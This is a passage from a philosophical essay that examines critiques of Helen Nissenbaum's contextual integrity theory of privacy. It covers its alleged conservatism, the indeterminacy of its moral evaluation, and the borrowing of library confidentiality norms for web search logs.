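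Walzer argued in his defence that shared meanings leave room for dissent, and that people can bring about reform by holding their society to its own ideals. The feminist political philosopher Susan Moller Okin replied, in a passage that McDonald and Forte quote at length, that the more completely one group dominates, and so the more dissent is needed, the less likely dissenting ideas are to appear or develop. Wives who grew up with the doctors' custom, for example, may think it considerate. Walzer's first test of justice is whether a system follows its society's shared understandings, and his second is whether it keeps dominance from extending across spheres. Okin concluded that the more easily a system can establish the ruling group's ideology as its shared understanding, and so pass the first test, the more unjust it is by the second.

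Unlike Walzer's theory, Nissenbaum's appeals to ethical and political values that do not depend on what the doctors in one town think medicine is for. These values resemble what some critics of Walzer, mentioned by McDonald and Forte, wanted: principles of justice that apply across communities. The evaluator can use them to avoid Cohen's dilemma, because she can condemn the doctors' custom for denying the wife's autonomy without pretending that the town already agrees with her.

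However, the evaluator considers these values only during the moral evaluation. In the earlier comparison of flows with norms, they can rely only on shared understandings, and Okin's argument applies there in full.

### When the reformer has to prove her case

In 2019, Nissenbaum cited not asking coworkers about their salaries as an example of an informational norm. Suppose a woman in an insurance office suspects that men who do the same job earn more than she does. She sends her colleagues a spreadsheet and asks them to enter their pay. She has committed a prima facie violation, so the presumption is against her.

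How much this matters depends on how much proof is needed to override the presumption. The 2004 article, as van de Poel quotes it, favours the entrenched framework "unless powerful reasons support change". Nissenbaum's 2010 book requires someone to demonstrate the "moral superiority" of the new practice. The 2019 article still presumes in favour of entrenched norms, but the evaluator compares the old and new practices and recommends one "on grounds of moral quality". If the presumption only breaks ties, it is unlikely to block a plainly just reform.

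But many just reforms are not clearly just in advance. The woman's best argument is that secrecy hides unequal pay. To show this she needs the salary figures, which her employer has and she can't get without breaking the norm. Until she has them, she can't justify breaking it. Someone who wants to change a traffic rule has an easier task, since anyone can count the accidents. A burden of proof that is fair for most norms can therefore be unfair for norms of secrecy, because following them hides the evidence needed to challenge them.

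Chesterton's fence helps her more than one might expect, because it protects a norm only until people understand why it exists. If the staff learned that the company had encouraged silence about pay to hold down wages, they would have met Chesterton's condition and could drop the norm. Nissenbaum's presumption doesn't lapse once people understand a norm, because it depends on the norm being a settled accommodation, whether or not anyone can explain it. But an evaluator could reasonably stop presuming that an accommodation exists once she knows that one side arranged the norm.

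Some ethicists avoid the burden by denying that established norms have moral authority. *Do patients and research subjects have a right to receive their genomic raw data?*, an ethical and legal analysis, starts from liberal egalitarianism and treats privacy as a means of protecting a wider system of liberal values and rights. It takes context into account but doubts that existing informational norms are morally binding. Suppose a laboratory customarily sends patients an interpreted report of a genetic test, and one patient asks for the raw data. An evaluator who started from rights would have no reason to count the laboratory's custom against the patient's request.

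This would also suit the woman with the spreadsheet. But the evaluator must first settle which rights people have, and a data broker will claim a right to trade. Dropping the presumption altogether would also remove the protection it would have given the people in Lotus's database. A more selective reform would keep the presumption against companies that want other people's data and relax it for people who want information about how others treat them.

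### When surveillance becomes normal

The worry that people lose their claim to privacy as they get used to surveillance is older than contextual integrity. The legal scholar Lisa Austin raised it in *Privacy and the Question of Technology* (2003), a year before Nissenbaum's article appeared. The problem affects any account that measures privacy by what people currently expect.

Suppose, for example, that one household in a street installs a doorbell camera that records everyone who passes and keeps the video for a month. Before then, neighbours could see who came to the door, but they kept no record, and the caller could see them too. An evaluator would flag the change, though few people would ask for a moral evaluation of a single doorbell. Ten years later, most houses have these cameras, and everyone expects front doors to record them. The manufacturer then adds software that recognises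 faces. The evaluator compares the new doorbell with the old ones, which already recorded every face, and finds that it adds only a name. An evaluator who compared it with the street before the first camera would find a much larger change.

In *Privacy Nicks* (2024), Hartzog and colleagues describe this process in privacy law. Privacy nicks are their term for small, frequent losses of privacy from devices such as doorbells, glasses and watches. Because the law ignores each nick, they argue, people get used to being watched and then become resigned to it, which changes what citizens and lawmakers think is reasonable. The legal threshold keeps moving until the test is "whatever people will tolerate".

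They are writing about the law, but their argument also applies to contextual integrity. Nissenbaum called the legal doctrine of a reasonable expectation of privacy "conceptually closely allied" to her theory. Litigation may add to the drift, since Diamantis predicts that judges who apply contextual integrity will generally favour companies.

A defender can answer that a norm is more than a habit. Nissenbaum uses the word for rules that prescribe behaviour as well as describe it. Drivers who speed break a rule even though speeding is common. Similarly, every house could have a doorbell camera while most people still thought the cameras were wrong. This is a good answer as long as people keep objecting. Once they stop, it depends on telling acceptance from resignation, which can look the same from outside, even in a survey. McDonald and Forte discuss research on teenagers whose seeming indifference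 to privacy can reflect a sense of futility.

The evaluator could also choose an older baseline and compare the face-recognising doorbell with the street before any cameras. But the theory doesn't specify how far back to go, and a general preference for older norms would restore the authority of customs that reformers had only recently overturned, including the custom of telling husbands first. So the obvious remedy for creeping surveillance makes old injustice harder to challenge. To avoid this, the evaluator has to ask which changes were improvements, and she can't determine that from when they happened.

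Austin suggests instead paying attention to "the distinctive features of information technology". Boa (2009) quotes this advice in *Surveillance & Reasonable Expectations of Privacy in Judicial Reasoning*, a study of four judgments by the Supreme Court of Canada. An evaluator who followed it would ask what the doorbell can do, such as list everyone who visited a house in March, and whom that list could hurt. People's habits do not change what the doorbell can do, and they probably have less effect on whom the list could hurt than on what people expect.

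### The exchange between O'Neill and van de Poel

O'Neill extended the theory beyond privacy, so the charge of conservatism applies there too. In her procedure, the evaluator asks whether a technology is likely to disrupt entrenched norms, whether those norms advance shared ends, and then whether any damage is bad all things considered. Van de Poel welcomed the procedure but argued that it would miss some serious wrongs.

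His first example was the coal plant. Coal plants damage the environment and may ultimately endanger the future of humanity, but they need not disrupt any entrenched norm, so an evaluator looking for broken norms may find none. When some energy technologies arrived, people had no relevant norms. Others reinforced existing norms from a time when environmental damage was not yet a major issue.

O'Neill conceded this but replied that the final step of her procedure allows the evaluator to appeal to ethical principles that the society does not hold. She imagined a society that prizes industry and wealth and places no value on nature. An outsider or a dissenter could work through the earlier steps, find no violation and still condemn the plants because nature has value in itself.

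Van de Poel also pointed to technology that strengthens existing inequalities without breaking a norm, which he thought was common among digital innovations. Suppose the insurance office buys software that calculates each person's raise as a percentage of current salary. Nobody's expectations change, but existing pay gaps widen a little each year.

O'Neill has a better answer. Her evaluator examines what the technology does to individual and shared ends even if it breaks no norm. The evaluator may also find that the society already had little integrity. By O'Neill's definition, integrity depends on how well norms serve shared ends, so an old norm can reduce integrity even when everyone follows it. An evaluator using this definition could examine the doctors' custom directly, whereas one following Nissenbaum's procedure would stop after finding that the custom conformed to established norms.

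The answer works only if people share the right ends. If everyone in the office wants equal pay, the software works against a shared end and the evaluator can say so. But if they all believe that men should earn more because they have families to support, the software serves a shared end, and Okin's objection to Walzer applies again.

Van de Poel also criticised Chesterton's fence, arguing that even if norms survive because they are useful, they may be useful only to the powerful. He added that the principle guards against changing norms too readily, but that in cases such as climate change the greater danger is changing them too slowly.

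O'Neill replied that the strength of the presumption varies, and gave three rules of thumb. The presumption is stronger for older norms, weaker when people understand well what a norm does, and weaker when circumstances have changed a great deal. The rules give mixed results for the three cases above.

| Norm | Age | Understanding of what it does | Change in surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors tell the husband first | Old: stronger | Good, since it keeps the husband in charge: weaker | Large, since wives make their own decisions elsewhere: weaker |
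| Colleagues do not ask about pay | Fairly old: stronger | Poor, since it may spare feelings or hold down wages: stronger | Small: little effect |
| Front doors record callers | About ten years: weaker | Fair, since it deters some thieves: somewhat weaker | Large, since software can now identify faces: weaker |

The rules deal well with creeping surveillance. A norm that is ten years old gets little protection, so the evaluator can question the cameras even though everyone is used to them. However, O'Neill cautions that new technologies such as the internet may already support so many other practices that people should take care when changing them.

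The rule about age is harder to defend for old injustices. O'Neill defends it on the grounds that an old practice probably plays an important role and that society has had time to notice and reduce its bad effects. But a society notices such effects mainly when the people who suffer them can speak and others listen. If wives who were never told their diagnoses did not complain for centuries, that would be poor evidence that the custom did them no harm. Age should count for less when the people harmed by a norm had little say in it.

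Still, the presumption in O'Neill's theory is weak enough for an evaluator to overturn a very old practice. Her example is pregnancy. An evaluator might find that artificial wombs would disrupt the norm that women have a special role in raising children, and might weaken the bond between parent and child, but would greatly improve the health of both and advance equality. If health and equality are among the society's deeper shared ends, the evaluator could approve of the change as an increase in integrity.

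### Whether the last step leaves the theory behind

O'Neill's procedure need not endorse a contented caste society, because its final step lets the evaluator reject a society's shared ends. For the coal plants, however, the first four steps contribute nothing to the verdict, which depends entirely on the evaluator's environmental ethics. An evaluator who believes that nature has value in itself would condemn the plants without those steps, and one who shares the society's love of industry would approve of the plants after completing them.

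O'Neill says that this step goes beyond the concept of contextual integrity, so she does not credit the concept with the verdict. She also argues that everyone has to evaluate by ends they actually hold, and she considers this essential to reasoning. That is true, but it means that a society's shared ends have authority only over evaluators who already accept them. The step defends the procedure, which still requires an impatient reformer to find out what she is about to disturb, but not the idea that a context's integrity can be the final standard for judging technology.

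An evaluator has to bring in ethics from outside the theory only when the shared ends are themselves unjust, and fewer injustices are of this kind than the coal example might suggest. People commonly accept fairness and health as ends while following norms that frustrate them, and the evaluator can then criticise those norms from within the theory. Nissenbaum's evaluator can use general ethical values from the start, so in this respect the original theory depends less on local agreement than the generalised one.

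### The tyranny of convention

Nissenbaum answered the charge of conservatism in 2019. She wrote that a theory would be too conservative if it always resisted departures from entrenched norms, partly because it could only describe norms, not evaluate them. She expected critical theorists to "chide" her for presuming that norms reflect a settled accommodation, when practices may be entrenched because powerful people favour them. If so, she hoped that her moral evaluation was as likely as any other method to expose "the tyranny of convention".

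This claim is modest and quite plausible. Applied to the doctors' custom, the evaluation would show that wives bear the risks, husbands gain control, and patients who don't know what is wrong with them cannot look after themselves. But nothing about the custom prompts an evaluation, so the tyranny it could expose continues until somebody departs from the custom or contests it.

The same article provides a way to fix this problem, because Nissenbaum accepts there that an evaluation can go ahead without a precedent. She was thinking of unprecedented technologies, but the method does not require the practice to be new, so an evaluator could assess even a very old custom in the same way.

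She would need some way to choose, since nobody can evaluate every custom. If she waited for complaints, she would miss the wives and the silent contributors to Wikipedia. McDonald and Forte propose making vulnerability a central concept in thinking about privacy, which suggests a better approach, to evaluate a norm when the people who bear its risks had little part in making it. The doctors' custom would qualify, and so would pay secrecy if the employer had imposed it. The doorbells would qualify too, because passers-by have no say in them. Some good norms would also come up for review, such as those that protect young children's school records, but they should pass easily. The presumption would then help decide close cases after an evaluation, but would no longer determine which norms are evaluated.

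## Does the moral evaluation settle anything?

Reviewing more norms helps only if evaluators can use the moral evaluation to tell a good norm from a bad one. They also turn to it when plausible contexts give different results, so it matters a good deal whether careful people who carry it out reach the same verdict.

Suppose a hospital has always shared patients' records only with the staff who treat them. A team of medical researchers asks for copies, with names, to find out which treatments work best. Sharing the records would be a prima facie violation, because the researchers do not treat the patients. The verdict then depends on the three layers of the moral evaluation. According to the objection from indeterminacy, two evaluators could work through these layers equally carefully and reach opposite verdicts.

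### Rule's critique

In *Contextual Integrity and its Discontents*, the sociologist James Rule (2019) argued that the theory promises a way to tell ethically justified disclosures from others by looking at the relationships and purposes of a setting, but does not deliver one. He thought it relied on an unrealistic picture of norms. In a passage that Diamantis quotes, he compared this picture to "a very complex and well-debugged computer program", with a routine for every part of social life. He thought real norms were mostly volatile and disputed, especially in fast-changing areas such as privacy. He also argued that any context allows several interpretations of the correct norm, and that thinkers tend to choose the one that suits opinions they already hold.

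Rule also objected to the step from how social life is to how it ought to be. The hospital's evaluator can observe that the staff keep records to themselves, but she can't learn by observation whether they should. He also doubted that reasonable observers would ever agree on which norm deserves to prevail, since they have different politics and personal histories. Even conscientious analysts with the same facts, he wrote, would not necessarily reach the same conclusions. He expected the evaluation to produce attempts at "friendly persuasion" more often than unique right answers. Prégent (2025) takes up both points in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*.

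Part of this argument is weaker than it seems, because people can disagree about a question that has a right answer, as when two doctors disagree about a diagnosis and one of them is right. If people choose the norms that suit their opinions, some of their disagreement comes from bias, which a fairer-minded evaluator might avoid. That bias would make the evaluation unreliable in practice, but it wouldn't show that the evaluation has no right answer.

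The remark about conscientious analysts goes further, because it does not depend on anyone being biased. Rule supports it by calling terms such as justice, equality and democracy essentially contested concepts, whose proper use people can dispute indefinitely with good arguments on several sides. If he is right, two evaluators could both appeal to justice, reason well and still disagree about the hospital's records.

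His complaint about deriving prescriptions from descriptions applies less widely. The evaluator bases her verdict not only on custom but also on fairness and autonomy, which are prescriptive from the start. The complaint applies most strongly when she appeals to contextual ends, because she first identifies them as facts about a social sphere and then uses them as standards for judging it.

### What health care is for

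In her 2010 book, Nissenbaum listed the prevailing values of American health care as relieving physical suffering, curing illness and promoting the health of individuals and of the population. Prégent, building on Rule, replies that an observer could find other values dominant in the same system, which works largely as a free market. These might include efficient diagnosis, getting drugs and treatments to market faster, and better communication between pharmacists and doctors.

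The two lists can lead to different verdicts. Suppose the researchers work for a drug company that wants the records to launch a near copy of a medicine already on sale. Sharing the records serves health care if speed to market is one of its ends, but if the ends are curing illness and relieving suffering, the copy contributes very little to them.

Both lists might be accurate, because "the ends of health care" can mean either the ends an existing system has or the ends it should have. Prégent observes that Nissenbaum generally seems to mean the ends a context should have, but that her procedure does not specify which to use.

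Each reading has a drawback. An evaluator who takes the ends of health care from the existing system can observe them, but if that system pursues revenue, she has to count revenue in a practice's favour. Cohen identified a similar problem for Walzer, who drew a community's standards from its own shared understandings. An evaluator who uses the ends that health care should have avoids this problem, but she needs a moral argument for those ends, and anyone who rejects the argument can reject the verdict too. The choice matters even more if, as *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) says, privacy norms are legitimate insofar as they support contextual ends, purposes and values. That formula omits general ethical values, so they cannot make up for a bad choice of ends.

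A defender could look for ends that make an activity the kind of activity it is, rather than relying on the habits of one system or the ideals of one evaluator. A system that brought drugs to market quickly but cured nobody would be failing as health care, but one that cured people slowly would not. Efficient diagnosis matters because it helps doctors treat people, so the items on the market observer's list are largely means to the items on Nissenbaum's. This is close to MacIntyre's distinction between internal and external goods, and it gives the evaluator a reason to disregard the drug company's launch date.

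Professional commitments are another possible source of values for the evaluation. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) treats someone who has taken the Hippocratic Oath as having deliberately adopted the values of the medical setting. A doctor who swore the oath has little reason to object if an evaluator judges her by it. But the hospital's managers and investors may decide what happens to the records, and they may not have sworn any oath.

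These approaches give the evaluator a short list of ends that nearly everyone accepts, but not a ranking. Nissenbaum's 2015 article has a longer list for American health care, divided into aims, such as preventing disease and repairing injuries, and values, including patient autonomy, equal access and frugality. Frugality is close to efficiency, so her dispute with the market observer is partly about how much efficiency matters. In 2019, she noted that people also disagree about whether doctors should respect whatever path a patient chooses or have a right and a duty to steer. She and three computer scientists had already conceded in a 2006 paper, quoted in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, that settling the ends of a context is not simple, even for health care, which they considered a relatively robust example.

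### Which values, what they mean and how to weigh them

Two people evaluating the hospital's records can disagree because they count different values, understand the same value differently or weigh the values differently. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), an empirical study of airline passenger screening, notes that critics have faulted the theory for giving no guidance on which values matter, whose values matter or how to weigh them.

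One evaluator might consider only the interests of the hospital's present patients, while the other includes people who will fall ill in ten years and could benefit from the research. Nissenbaum includes a wide range of interests at this stage, even those of dating site users who want the most robust partners. The ends of health care may count against the dating site later, but nothing excludes its users from the first layer. Future patients might even count twice, because they have an interest in a cure and because curing people is an end of health care.

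Evaluators who count the same values may still mean different things by them. Two evaluators may both care about autonomy, but one thinks the hospital has to ask each patient before sharing a record, while the other thinks it is enough to let patients refuse. Diamantis raises a similar question about freedom, which can mean freedom from interference or the ability to do what one wants. For a patient with an incurable disease, freedom from interference favours confidentiality, but the ability to do what she wants may favour research that could one day let her live normally.

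The evaluators can agree on everything else and still disagree about weights. Suppose both score confidentiality and sharing out of ten on each layer, and they agree on every score. Confidentiality scores higher on interests because it spares patients the risk of exposure, and sharing scores higher on contextual ends because it supports research that leads to cures.

| | Keep records confidential | Share with researchers |
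|---|---|---|
| Interests | 6 | 4 |
| Ethical and political values | 5 | 5 |
| Contextual ends | 4 | 7 |
| Total with equal weights | 15 | 16 |
| Total with double weight on interests | 21 | 20 |

With equal weights, sharing wins 16 to 15. If interests count double, confidentiality wins 21 to 20. Confidentiality is two points ahead on interests and three points behind on ends, so it wins when interests have more than one and a half times the weight of ends. The evaluators have to decide whether they do, and can reach opposite verdicts even though neither has misread a fact or misunderstood a value.

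The theory doesn't supply scores or weights, or specify that evaluators should add the layers together. Two reasonable readings of it give opposite verdicts on the same scores. In 2015, Nissenbaum wrote that the third layer "may resolve the conflict" between competing interests and values, which suggests using contextual ends as a tie-breaker. On that reading, confidentiality wins 11 to 9 on the first two layers, so the evaluator never considers the ends. If legitimacy depends on contextual ends alone, as the formula in *Countering Privacy Nihilism* suggests, sharing wins 7 to 4.

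A defender may point out that moral judgement seldom involves a points system, and that people make sound comparisons without one. But even without points, the evaluators would still disagree about whether protecting today's patients matters more than finding cures.

### Evaluators who want a particular answer

This freedom helps people who have already decided what verdict they want. Prégent warns that someone with bad intentions could manipulate the evaluation. A hospital that hoped to sell its records could declare that spreading knowledge is an end of health care, give that end a high weight, and publish a methodical report that supports the sale.

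The legal scholar Neil Richards also considers the theory manipulable. Diamantis cites his book *Why Privacy Matters* (2021), which describes it as a "theory of creepy". In an interview with the privacy scholar Daniel Solove, Richards defined creepiness as the felt violation of social expectations about privacy and called it a terrible test. It rules out practices that seem threatening only at first, such as paying by credit card on a website, and misses practices that people never hear about, such as secret scoring by lenders or employers. It is also malleable, because companies and governments work hard to lower people's expectations.

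Most of this criticism applies better to people's feelings than to Nissenbaum's procedure. An evaluator who knows about a secret credit score can compare it with lending norms and assess its fairness, even if the people it affects have never felt anything. Companies can shift entrenched norms by lowering expectations, as happened with doorbell cameras. But getting people used to a practice doesn't make it fair, so the moral evaluation offers some protection. The danger in that step is choosing the ends and weights to fit the answer, as the hospital did.

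### When contextual ends decide the matter

Contextual ends do resolve some conflicts. Suppose a voter uses the city's printed receipt to sell her vote. She and the buyer both gain, and both might appeal to their freedom to bargain. But an election exists to record what citizens themselves want, and it cannot do that if they sell their votes. Nissenbaum argues that ballot secrecy promotes democracy itself as well as protecting individual voters from intimidation. Her 2019 article notes that constituents, by contrast, may see how their representatives vote. The same end explains this difference, because representatives, unlike ordinary voters, have to answer to the public for their votes. An evaluator who knew only that votes were sensitive information could not easily explain it.

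Elections are a favourable case for the moral evaluation, because few people dispute their basic purpose and the effect of letting voters prove their choices is easy to predict. Postal voting is harder to evaluate because it helps more people take part but also lets a domineering husband watch his wife fill in her ballot. Participation and free choice are both democratic ends, so appealing to democracy doesn't determine which should take priority.

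Nissenbaum's argument about patients who avoid doctors also helps because it lets evaluators measure a harm of sharing on the same scale as its benefit. Suppose the hospital's evaluators learn that many patients would stay away if researchers could read their records. Untreated illnesses would offset the cures, so the evaluators lower sharing's score on contextual ends from 7 to 4. Sharing now scores no higher than confidentiality on any layer and lower on interests. Confidentiality therefore scores higher overall with any weights that give interests some importance, so the evaluators no longer need to agree on the weights.

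This is a considerable strength, because it can turn a dispute about values into a question that evidence can answer. But the evidence has to be fairly decisive. If only a few patients would stay away, the score might drop to 6, and the verdict would again depend on whether interests matter more than ends. The evaluators may also not know how patients would react, in which case a survey or a trial period might help. That uncertainty is different from indeterminacy, which is the disagreement that would remain even if they knew.

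### Do rival theories do better?

Theories of privacy based on consent or secrecy also require judgement. Suppose everyone admitted to the hospital signs a form that allows "research". A man who arrives with a broken hip may sign it without reading it, and people can reasonably disagree about whether he consented. His record may also reveal an inherited disease that his brother has, and his brother signed nothing. If privacy means secrecy, someone has to decide whether a diagnosis is still secret after thirty members of staff have read it.

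Nissenbaum finds the same problem in the fair information practice principles, a set of rules behind most data protection policies. These require an organisation to state its purposes and use the data only for them. But the principles don't specify which purposes are legitimate, so a company can state a broad purpose and still comply. She cites the legal scholar Fred Cate, who argued that the principles offer procedural guidance but no determinate protection.

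Richards, too, rejects control as the basis of privacy, partly because other people's choices can affect a person's privacy, as when her brother uploads his own genome to a public repository. He told the journalist Julia Angwin that privacy is about power, not creepiness, control or contextual integrity. In his interview with Solove, he recommended a duty of loyalty and laws that would, in most cases, require organisations to use data for the benefit of the people it describes. This gives more guidance than Nissenbaum does on how to weigh competing interests, since it puts those people's interests first. But someone would still have to decide whether research that may help a patient in twenty years is for her benefit.

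Diamantis accepts that every theory of privacy leaves some questions open, but argues that some leave more open than others. He argues that contextual integrity must leave more open than narrower theories because it requires people to balance more values whose meaning they dispute. Under a consent theory, a company that never discloses what it does with data clearly violates privacy. Under a theory that separates public from private, so does an unwarranted search of a bedside diary. Under contextual integrity there may be no clear violations, because every flow of information promotes some values and hinders others.

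The hospital example partly supports him. An option that is better on every layer wins however the layers are weighted, but each added layer gives it another chance to be worse on something. Some cases are still clear. A doctor who sells diagnoses to an advertiser makes money, and wealth is a value, but hardly any reasonable weighting would let that gain outweigh the harm to patients and to medicine. Conflicting values make a case hard only if the considerations on each side are fairly close in weight.

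A theory can give definite answers that are wrong. A rule that permits anything mentioned in a company's terms gives a quick answer in most cases, and Nissenbaum developed contextual integrity partly because such answers were so poor. But the faults of other theories show only that hers is no worse. In 2007, she described contextual integrity as a normative model for evaluating flows of information, so a fairer test is how much it helps an evaluator.

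### What a procedure can do without fixing an answer

A procedure may help people reason even if it doesn't lead them all to the same conclusion. *Group discussion improves discrimination between privacy contexts* provides some indirect evidence for this. It reports two preregistered experiments with 118 participants, who judged whether sharing data was acceptable in a range of contexts, then judged again after either talking to peers or thinking alone. Their first answers distinguished only weakly between contexts. Discussion made their judgements more discriminating than solitary reflection did.

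Noticing differences between contexts is part of applying contextual integrity well. But people can draw finer distinctions without drawing the right ones, and two groups that both learn to draw finer distinctions might end up disagreeing more. The experiments also tested discussion with peers, not a three-layer evaluation. They support the general idea that how people deliberate affects the quality of their judgements, but Nissenbaum needs a stronger claim than that.

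The layers have a more practical use for the hospital's evaluators, who can see from them that they disagree about the relative importance of interests and ends. They can then stop arguing about fairness, on which the options tie. They may also find a better option. Nissenbaum points out that regulators can adjust a flow by restricting its recipients, specifying particular fields of information or changing the transmission principle. The hospital could remove the names from the records before sharing them. If nobody could recover the names, this option might score 6, 5 and 6. With equal weights it would total 17, against 15 for confidentiality and 16 for sharing with names. With double weight on interests it would total 23, against 21 and 20. Both evaluators would choose it, even if they still disagreed about the weights.

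We can't reasonably expect a theory of privacy to give a single answer in every case. People face hard choices about privacy because they care about several things at once, and a theory that always gave one answer would probably be ignoring some of them. But a theory should at least lead people who weigh these things differently but reasonably to the same verdict in clear cases. In harder cases, it should help them identify what they disagree about and which facts would change their minds. Contextual integrity does this for the doctor's sale and, to a useful extent, for the hospital's records.

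Nissenbaum could do more to remove the avoidable indeterminacy by specifying whether contextual ends are the ends a context has or the ends it should have, and whether they take priority over the other layers, count alongside them or only break ties. None of this requires numbers. In the hospital's case, giving the ends priority would lead to the opposite verdict from using them only to break ties.

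Anyone who uses the evaluation to make decisions for other people should rank their priorities in advance. Diamantis worries about judges who would have to balance values without such a ranking, and the same worry applies to a hospital board. If the board sets its priorities only after it knows who is asking, it may give cures more weight when the request comes from a university it admires.

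## New technologies: borrowed norms and missing norms

A hospital board that receives a request for patients' records can check how its staff have handled those records until now, but when web search engines appeared, there was no established norm for what a company could do with a list of everything a person had looked up. Nissenbaum borrowed a norm from the public library. Two of her critics, Prégent and Diamantis, have since analysed the same case using other comparisons. Their versions and hers show how far the verdict depends on what the evaluator chooses to compare the practice with.

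### Web searches and the public library

In 2007, Nissenbaum wrote that the wholesale logging of web searches had recently "engrossed" her. A year of someone's queries can reveal an illness, a loss of faith or a plan to leave a husband. In her 2010 book, which Prégent examines closely, she argued that libraries and the Web are both public repositories of knowledge and information. On this view, searching the Web is the modern form of searching a library's catalogue, consulting its reference books or borrowing from its shelves.

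| Parameter | Public library | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Reader | User |
| Sender | Reader | User |
| Recipient | Librarian | Search company and anyone it shares the logs with |
| Information type | Catalogue searches, books consulted, loans | Search queries |
| Transmission principle | Strict confidentiality | On the company's terms |

Under the library's norm, what a reader looks up stays between the reader and the librarians. Nissenbaum took this norm from the American Library Association's Library Bill of Rights and concluded that similarly strict confidentiality should govern web searches. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, she added that search companies should perhaps delete their records promptly, as many public libraries do. A company can't leak a deleted record, surrender it under a legal order or decide years later to sell it.

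### The same case with other choices

Prégent accepts Nissenbaum's description of the library as a public repository of information, and argues that it also fits newspapers, magazines, radio, television news and the Yellow Pages. In these media, the prevailing principle is openness. Someone who compared search engines with them might conclude that logging searches breaks no norm.

Prégent then returns to the library but picks a different norm. After September 11, 2001, the USA Patriot Act allowed librarians to pass borrowing records to the government. If that were the library's prevailing norm, search companies could pass their logs to the government too. Prégent thinks this choice would be understandable at a time when many people put security first.

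Diamantis also uses the library comparison, but he focuses on what libraries require of their readers. He had to hand over his driving licence to get his son a library card. If Google is like a library, he argues, it could demand a name, a photograph and a home address before anyone runs a search. It might even complain that people who search without identifying themselves are violating its privacy.

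Neither critic wants these results. They offer them as verdicts that someone could reach by following the theory.

| Evaluator | Setting used for comparison | Norm chosen | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissenbaum | Public library | Librarians keep readers' searches confidential | Sharing search logs is a breach |
| Prégent, first variant | Newspapers or broadcasting | Information is open to all | Logging conforms |
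| Prégent, second variant | Public library | Librarians may give records to the government | Government access conforms |
| Diamantis | Public library | Borrowers identify themselves | The company may demand identification |

The comparison with newspapers is the weakest because it matches up different flows of information. Openness in journalism concerns what newspapers publish, whereas a search query is information that a user gives the company. The right counterpart is what publishers do with information about their readers. Prégent's point survives if magazines are the example instead, since their publishers have long rented out subscriber lists to advertisers. Someone who started from that practice could reasonably conclude that a search company may sell information about its users' interests.

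The table overstates how much the Patriot Act changes. The act adds the government as a recipient but does not permit sharing with advertisers, so the norm of confidentiality could still apply to everyone else. It is also doubtful that the act shows what the library's norm is. All fifty states protect the confidentiality of library records in some form, so even someone who equated norms with law would have to choose between federal and state law.

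Diamantis's version does not distinguish borrowing from browsing. Zimmer's *Introduction*, an editorial for a journal on intellectual freedom, lists limited tracking, short retention of data and anonymous browsing among librarians' established practices. Anyone can walk into a public library and read an encyclopaedia without a card. Libraries identify borrowers because they want their books back, and a person who runs a search has nothing to return. But Diamantis does show that the original comparison was somewhat loose, because it treated loans and catalogue searches alike even though a library asks for identification only for loans.

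Each variant has an answer, but reaching it required an argument about which features of a library matter. The procedure requires the evaluator to find the entrenched norm but includes no method for making that argument.

### Prégent's two problems

Prégent names two weaknesses in the procedure. The problem of invalid comparison arises when someone judges a practice in one context by the norms of another, as with search engines and newspapers. The problem of the prevailing norm arises when a single context has several candidate norms, such as the librarians' code and the Patriot Act, and the evaluator must decide which should prevail. Like Rule, she thinks reasonable observers will seldom agree on that.

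Prégent argues that the moral evaluation, which a defender might expect to catch such mistakes, applies only to practices that the comparison has already flagged. If a search company chose magazines as its comparison, it would find that its practice conformed to their norms, and the analysis would end before the moral evaluation.

Prégent's more ambitious claim is that borrowing norms contradicts the theory's own account of why norms have authority. Nissenbaum holds that the norms of a context deserve respect because a particular society has shaped them over time to suit that context's purposes. The library's norms developed among readers and librarians, and Prégent argues that applying them to Google separates them from the history that justified them. She would allow a library's norms for paper records to govern computer records in the same library, but she wants a new rule forbidding comparisons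 between contexts.

This argument is half right. Searchers and search companies had never reached the settled accommodation on which the presumption rests, so the library's norm can't by itself put the burden of proof on Google. But the moral evaluation can also support a norm, and its reasons can apply where the norm has no history. Confidentiality helps readers because people avoid awkward questions when they think someone is watching, whether they are in a reading room or searching on a laptop.

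A borrowed norm is therefore like a foreign court's judgment, which a judge may adopt if she finds the reasoning persuasive but is not bound to follow. In the terms of the theory's glossary, the logging of searches was a lacuna, not a breach, so Nissenbaum should have gone to the moral evaluation without presuming for or against it.

She could also reply that she borrowed nothing. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, she denies that the internet is a context. People bank, shop, worship and study online, and she thinks the norms of those activities still apply there. A customer expects the same confidentiality from a bank online, by telephone or in a branch. By the same reasoning, a student who searches for the causes of the First World War is doing research, and the norms of research already apply to her.

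This is a good answer for the student, but it fits awkwardly with the 2010 book, which Prégent quotes as placing search logs "in the context of the Web". It also covers only some searches. People use the same search box to find shoes, symptoms and former boyfriends, so a company that logs every search would need different norms for each kind.

Prégent's proposed rule has a similar difficulty. It forbids comparisons between contexts, so she needs a way to tell when two contexts are different, but she sets that question aside for lack of space. Suppose a reader in a library types the same words into a catalogue terminal and into a search engine on the computer next to it. To apply the rule, somebody would have to decide whether the two searches took place in different contexts.

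### What makes one analogy better than another

Everyone who reasons from precedent borrows norms to some extent, because no two cases are exactly alike. Even the comparison Prégent allows, between paper and computer records in one library, depends on a judgement that the differences don't matter. They might matter, because a computer can list everyone who checked out a certain book far faster than a clerk with a drawer of cards can.

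People also used analogies to defend some norms that are now well established. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* quotes Andrew Mellon, the US Treasury secretary, who argued in 1925 that taxpayers are honest about their income because the information stops with the government: "It is like confiding in one's lawyer." Mellon took his comparison from another context, but few people would now call the confidentiality of tax returns illegitimate for that reason.

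Nissenbaum advises choosing analogies by function or purpose, not by how similar the actions look. The disputed versions of the library case suggest some ways to make this advice stricter. The people in the two settings should have corresponding roles, which rules out comparing a reader's query to a newspaper's story. The reason for the norm should also hold in the new setting. This requirement supports carrying over confidentiality but not the demand for identification.

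Trying several analogies with the same function also helps. Bookshops and video rental shops also supply people with things to read or watch. In the United States, the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 restricts what rental shops may disclose, and Nissenbaum argues that the same limits should apply to companies that rent films online. When several good analogies support the same norm, the choice between them matters less. Magazine subscriptions still support a different norm, because publishers rent out their subscriber lists, although someone could object that publishers adopted this practice for their own benefit and readers never accepted it.

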